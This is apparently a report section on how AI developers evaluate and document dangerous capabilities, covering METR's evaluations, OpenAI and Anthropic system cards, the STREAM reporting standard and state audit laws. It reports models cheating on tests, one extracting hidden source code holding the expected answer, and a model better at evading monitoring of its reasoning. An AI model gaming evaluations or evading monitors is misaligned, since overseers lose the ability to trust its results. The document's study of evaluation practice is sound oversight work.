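Suppose that careless developers leave a critical fault in 20% of their programs and disciplined ones in 5%. A reader who assumed a developer was careless, then learns it is disciplined, can raise their confidence that its program has no such fault from 80% to 95% before seeing any test. Learning that Larch's evaluators are disciplined justifies no such increase, because their discipline only affects how much to trust a result, and there is no result. A skilled team might even be a slightly bad sign, if developers put their best evaluators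 on the models that worry them most.

An evaluation can lead to a safer model if the developer responds to its findings by retraining the model or adding safeguards. This does not help when the measurement is missing, because the developer has no finding to respond to.

McDermid doubts that disciplined development makes software more reliable. If that doubt is correct, aviation is a poor precedent for trusting process. Even if disciplined development does work, it works by changing the software, and an evaluation cannot change the model it tests, so aviation would still not show that good process can replace a missing measurement.

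### Training choices are also process

A defender of the argument can reply that AI developers have a process too, in which they choose the training data, the computing budget and what to reward. A developer that leaves papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data may produce a model that knows less about them, just as code review may produce a program with fewer faults. Such facts about the process are evidence about the model, even without a test.

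The reply is correct, and evaluators already use such evidence. When METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself outside human control, it cited the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. But METR had also measured the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. The facts about training helped METR extend earlier findings to a similar model.

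Facts about training are much weaker evidence when used alone. Suppose a developer removed the same dangerous papers from the training data of four earlier models, and good tests found that all four lacked the capability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability that a fifth such model also lacks it is 5/6, or 83%. The probability could be lower if the fifth model is much larger, since it might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Littlewood and Strigini found no good measure of how similar two software projects are, and there is no agreed measure for two training runs either.

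The reply also changes the developer's claim. Good training choices can be some evidence that Larch lacks a capability, but the skill, independence and effort of its evaluators still cannot. A developer making this argument should describe those choices and show that they limited the capability in models it could test.

### An evaluation without a firm number

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had good access, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI also supplied instructions for setting up its own harness.

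METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the attempts also removed all of METR's data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard method gives the lowest figure. That makes it the least cautious choice for arguing that a model lacks a capability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

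METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore based its conclusion on other measurements and did not ask readers to trust its skill in place of a result.

This substitute evidence is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend drawn from earlier models is least reliable when a new model departs from it, the case an evaluator most needs to catch. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

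OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, found misbehaviour and reported it to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious misalignment, but added that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Good monitoring is useful here because it found something; otherwise, a reader could not tell whether the model was well behaved or hiding its misbehaviour.

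### What developers can do instead

A developer without a reliable measurement can assume that the model has the capability, rely on safeguards, delay the release, or build a better test, and OpenAI has done all four.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI also treated its gpt-5-thinking model as having "High" capability that August.

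This reverses the burden of proof. The developer no longer has to show that the model is incapable, so a poor test does less damage. However, the safeguards may block harmless questions from legitimate users, such as biologists.

Precaution still needs a trigger, usually a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be treated this way. The model passed all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, which cover professional capture-the-flag exercises, real flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out.

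OpenAI describes excellent results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. A model can therefore stay below High by falling short on one of them, so this part of the decision is still an inability argument. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges run. When the margin is this small, a broken tool or a weak prompt could decide whether a model gets the extra safeguards. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which removes one source of false reassurance.

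Treating the capability as present helps only if the safeguards work. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The uncertainty is then about whether the safeguards work, which testers can often study more directly than the capability because they can attack the safeguards and count how often harmful requests get through.

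British nuclear regulators have taken a similar approach to software whose reliability cannot be measured. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's designers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever process produced it. If the plant needs more protection, the designers must add separate safety mechanisms. This is a better precedent for AI than the aviation argument, because the safety of the whole system does not depend on a claim that nobody can check. It does not help a developer that publishes its model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

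Delay is the safest choice when safeguards are not ready, but it produces no knowledge unless someone uses the time to test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Delaying only the release would not have been enough, because a model this capable can do damage during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the early evidence about Astra as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards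 throughout training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept testing, and by 1 September had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. If OpenAI had assumed that Astra was below Critical because of the quality of its first evaluations, it would have been wrong by its own later account.

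Models outgrow tests faster than evaluators can build better ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Five months later, it could not get a firm measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol. More long tasks might have narrowed the confidence intervals, but METR would also have needed tasks on which the model could not cheat. Until such tests are available, a developer should assume that its model has the dangerous capability in question.

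## Documents offered in place of test results

When a developer publishes a long document about its testing, it can be hard for readers to notice that it contains no results. They learn that tests took place, that staff discussed them and that a policy governed the work, and they may assume that somebody measured what the model can do.

### Five substitutes for a score

The simplest substitute for test results is a statement that testing happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) relayed the company's assurance that "extensive safety evaluations were conducted before release", without giving any results. News stories have to be short, and the wording is the outlet's paraphrase. But the statement would be true even if the model had succeeded at every dangerous task in the tests.

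A developer's launch page may give a finding about a model without a figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model as having "a much lower ability to perform cybersecurity tasks" than the company's Opus models, and links to a system card with detailed evaluations. The comparison alone doesn't place Sonnet 5 below any threshold, because the Opus models are strong and a much weaker model could still help a novice attacker.

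Staff opinion tends to replace scores once models are too capable for the tests to measure. The clearest case is Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review showed that "none of the 16" was a poor summary of their answers. Such opinions have some value because people who use a model every day have seen it fail at real work, but a survey leaves out most of what they saw. If each employee had listed three tasks that the model recently failed, a reviewer could have checked the list.

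In September 2026, Anthropic offered more than opinion for a similar verdict, that Claude Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It cited outside tests and internal measures of how fast its research was moving. According to the system card's summary, these measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That could mean no acceleration or one just short of a doubling, so readers need the underlying figure.

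A developer could also cite a company-wide certificate as evidence about one model. There is no well-known example of this in a system card. The nearest published case is the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which lists ISO 42001 audits among the evidence about elicitation but labels them indirect. Developers are probably more tempted to do this in sales material, where buyers ask whether a product is safe and the certificate is already on the website.

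Plans can also be mistaken for results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote OpenAI's promise that the information it publishes will include "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category". That promise doesn't prove that OpenAI published the evaluations for a particular model, but the model's own system card would. For the models released in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the evaluations behind its biological, cyber and self-improvement thresholds.

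The exact wording of a commitment also matters. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.6, which had misquoted a commitment from an earlier card. The commitment covered "all future frontier models" that exceed the capabilities of Opus 4.5, but the misquotation left out "frontier". As the frontier advances, a small new model may exceed Opus 4.5 without being a frontier model, and the commitment as originally worded would not cover it.

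The last substitute for test results is a checklist completed for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues worry that outside auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers does not take effect until 2028, so this example is hypothetical. Larch's developer might tick three boxes to confirm that it ran a dangerous capability evaluation, had senior staff review the results and followed its own framework. It could truthfully tick the same boxes even if Larch had solved 12 exercises and the developer had then added safeguards.

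Developers also publish unfavourable results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and praises the company for admitting this. OpenAI also disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Nobody could have inferred either fact from a description of OpenAI's procedures.

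### Striking out the scores

Readers can check any of the five substitutes by striking out every test result, including results stated in words, such as "the model could not plan the attack", and looking at what the document still shows about this particular model. If there are no results to strike out, the document contained no direct evidence. If a verdict remains, the reader has to find out what supports it.

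Suppose Larch's developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate lists the organisation, the standard, the activities covered, the certifying body and some dates. It includes no test score and does not mention checkpoint 0412. It may be a reason to expect orderly records of Cyber-20, but not a low score.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, group ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use internally to govern their AI. They also adopt a distinction between *process audits*, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and *technology-oriented audits*, which examine an AI system's properties and capabilities. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs a technology-oriented audit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a process audit.

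Their own method combines the two because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They treat it as a widely accepted premise that a better process leads to a better system, and note that testing this would take long-term studies across several fields. They tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents and a tool for allocating housing assistance, so their early evidence that it works gives little indication of whether it would work for tests of dangerous capabilities.

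Certificates also change too slowly to reflect each new model. Anthropic released new models on 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. A certificate issued at the start of July would have read the same after each release.

Applying the check to a system card gives a different outcome. The table shows the results for four verdicts in the executive summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5.

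| Verdict | Results to strike out | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks CB-2 capabilities. | Modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, and persistent weaknesses | The verdict and a list of safeguards |
| It is far from replacing research staff. | Internal measures of research speed, and outside tests | The verdict |
| There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. | It matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every reported cyber test. | The verdict |
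| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. | None in the same sentence | The verdict and a reference to the August 2026 Risk Report |

The verdicts on CB-2 and on research staff would have no support without the test results. This counts in the card's favour, because it means Anthropic based those verdicts on findings about this model. It does not show whether the findings are good enough.

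The cyber verdict shows that the check can establish whether results are present, but not whether they support the conclusion. If a model does at least as well as its predecessors on every test, that is no reason to think it lacks a new ability. A reader would have to look in the card's cyber chapter for evidence about novel attacks.

The alignment verdict still stands because it rests on a different document. In *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier system card, hugobowne explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its models, while each system card covers a single release. When a release is far more capable than earlier models, the company has to explain what that means for its last Risk Report. Citing the August report is therefore legitimate, but readers still need results from Opus 5.5 to show that the report's conclusion applies to a model released in late September.

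Anthropic had also argued by comparison in July, when it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. An argument like this needs one set of results to show that the older model was safe and another to show that the new one is no more dangerous. Without the second set, it supports a conclusion only about the older model.

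The two models must also be scored on the same version of the test. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because graders, datasets and other measurement details change over time. A developer that relies on a comparison should therefore rerun the older model on the current version of the test.

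### How much developers' reports leave out

A report may instead give a score without the information needed to interpret it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard to address this problem in chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 questions, in six groups, cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of results. Some questions are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

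Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers rated the reporting separately. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to comment.

| Report and test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
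| OpenAI o3, questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3, long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported test | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Best practice found in any of the reports | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The last row combines the best reporting on each criterion, and it shows that developers could have improved their reporting considerably by copying one another. For instance, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic included without confidence intervals.

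No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three, all of which matter for an inability argument. None of the reports included a sample question, which a specialist could use to judge whether the test covers the difficult steps. None fully described the elicitation, so a reader could not tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or from weak elicitation. None specified what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

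Missing details can also hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models may have reached the highest score this easier format allows. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the equal scores would have misled anyone who used them to argue that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

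A missing baseline had a similar effect on Google's report, which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison somewhat overstates Gemini's relative performance on the virology test, because the experts took the harder version.

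These ratings measure the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion if the developer described it well enough, and an excellent test could score poorly if the developer wrote only two lines about it. All three raters had helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed available, which favours the companies. The ratings reflect reporting as of spring 2025, and later cards may score higher.

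A reader also needs to know which risks the tests covered. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers. It credited Anthropic with running its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, but found no evaluation of chemical risk by Anthropic or by outsiders. A statement that a developer "assessed chemical and biological risk" could hide such a gap.

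STREAM allows a developer to leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement. Reed and colleagues would have counted such a statement as meeting the criterion. Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful about publication. They write that public information rarely allows outsiders to tell whether a developer "softened or withheld" negative findings, and conclude that auditors need access to non-public records.

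### Results and records in current rules

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the most demanding American state law on this subject. It requires both results and records, but its audits mainly cover the records. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Larch's developer could presumably summarise the result as either "1 out of 20, against a threshold of 5" or "below the threshold", and only the first shows how close the model came to the threshold.

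The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on developers' safety frameworks, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, report whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain each deviation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly as examining model risks and mitigations. The Act's quoted wording is narrower and is the better guide to what an auditor has to conclude.

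What such an audit shows about a model therefore depends on the developer's own framework. If Larch's developer has promised to fine-tune every model on solved exercises before testing it, the auditor can check whether that happened on 4–8 May. If the developer has promised only to "conduct appropriate evaluations", it can comply by running a very weak test. In either case, a finding of compliance does not mean that Larch lacks the capability.

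The law has useful protections against a careless or biased audit. Skadden reports that auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Crowell & Moring adds that the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it published. The public is guaranteed only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. Because the audit is annual, it may cover a model that the developer has already replaced.

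California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors but set no test for a model to pass.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring results. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, including how they evaluated the model and what they found. The public may see only a summary. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not specify the form of evaluation, so a company could honour it with detailed results or with a description of its procedures.

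Of these measures, the European code gives a regulator the most direct evidence about a particular model, and Illinois will provide the strongest outside check on whether a developer did what it said it would. Neither gives the public enough information to judge a result like Larch's independently.

### The case for documentation

Good records make errors traceable. In the change log of its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports correcting one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The correction is trivial, but a reader who finds both figures can tell which is right. OpenAI (2026) made a more important entry in the log for GPT-6 Astra's card, noting that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Without this note, someone comparing an old copy with a new one might think that the model had changed.

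Records mattered more in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested several configurations of one checkpoint with different safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help in evading screening. With the external filters turned off, an early configuration rarely refused these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had usually refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

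SecureBio recorded the dates and configurations, so "rarely refused" and "refused every request" do not contradict each other. The finding is about safeguards, so it cannot support an inability argument. SecureBio also published its capability results, which were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no distinct jump.

Supporters of documentation also argue that it assigns responsibility, since a named person must vouch for each claim. This is plausible, but few researchers have tested it. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reviews the claimed benefits of safety cases, including clearer responsibility and better-organised information. It calls the evidence for these benefits "poor", because it comes mostly from interviews and accounts of single projects. The paper also notes that writing a safety case costs money, which probably comes out of other safety work. A developer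 with a week left before release might learn more by fine-tuning the model again than by polishing its report.

Documentation can also let others rerun the work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require such documentation for papers about the safety of frontier models. The proposal covers claims that a model lacks a worrying capability and claims that an evaluation was thorough enough to justify a release. The rules would apply to any paper that reports a test for such a capability, whatever the result, so researchers could not avoid them by reporting that they found nothing.

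Outsiders often cannot rerun a test, even from a full description, because it may have used a private version of the model or a private harness, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, the records would be useful mainly to an auditor with access to both. Keeping them need not take long, since STREAM includes a three-page template and Larch's testers could fill in much of it from their run logs. Filling it in afterward would be harder, particularly when developers are in a hurry. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days.

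Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly for examining a company's processes. They hold that risk comes from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and governance, so someone who tests a model in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk. This is right, so the strike-out check applies only to claims about what a model can do. If the claim is that thieves could not copy Larch's weights, the access logs and the results of a simulated break-in are direct evidence, and the score on Cyber-20 is irrelevant.
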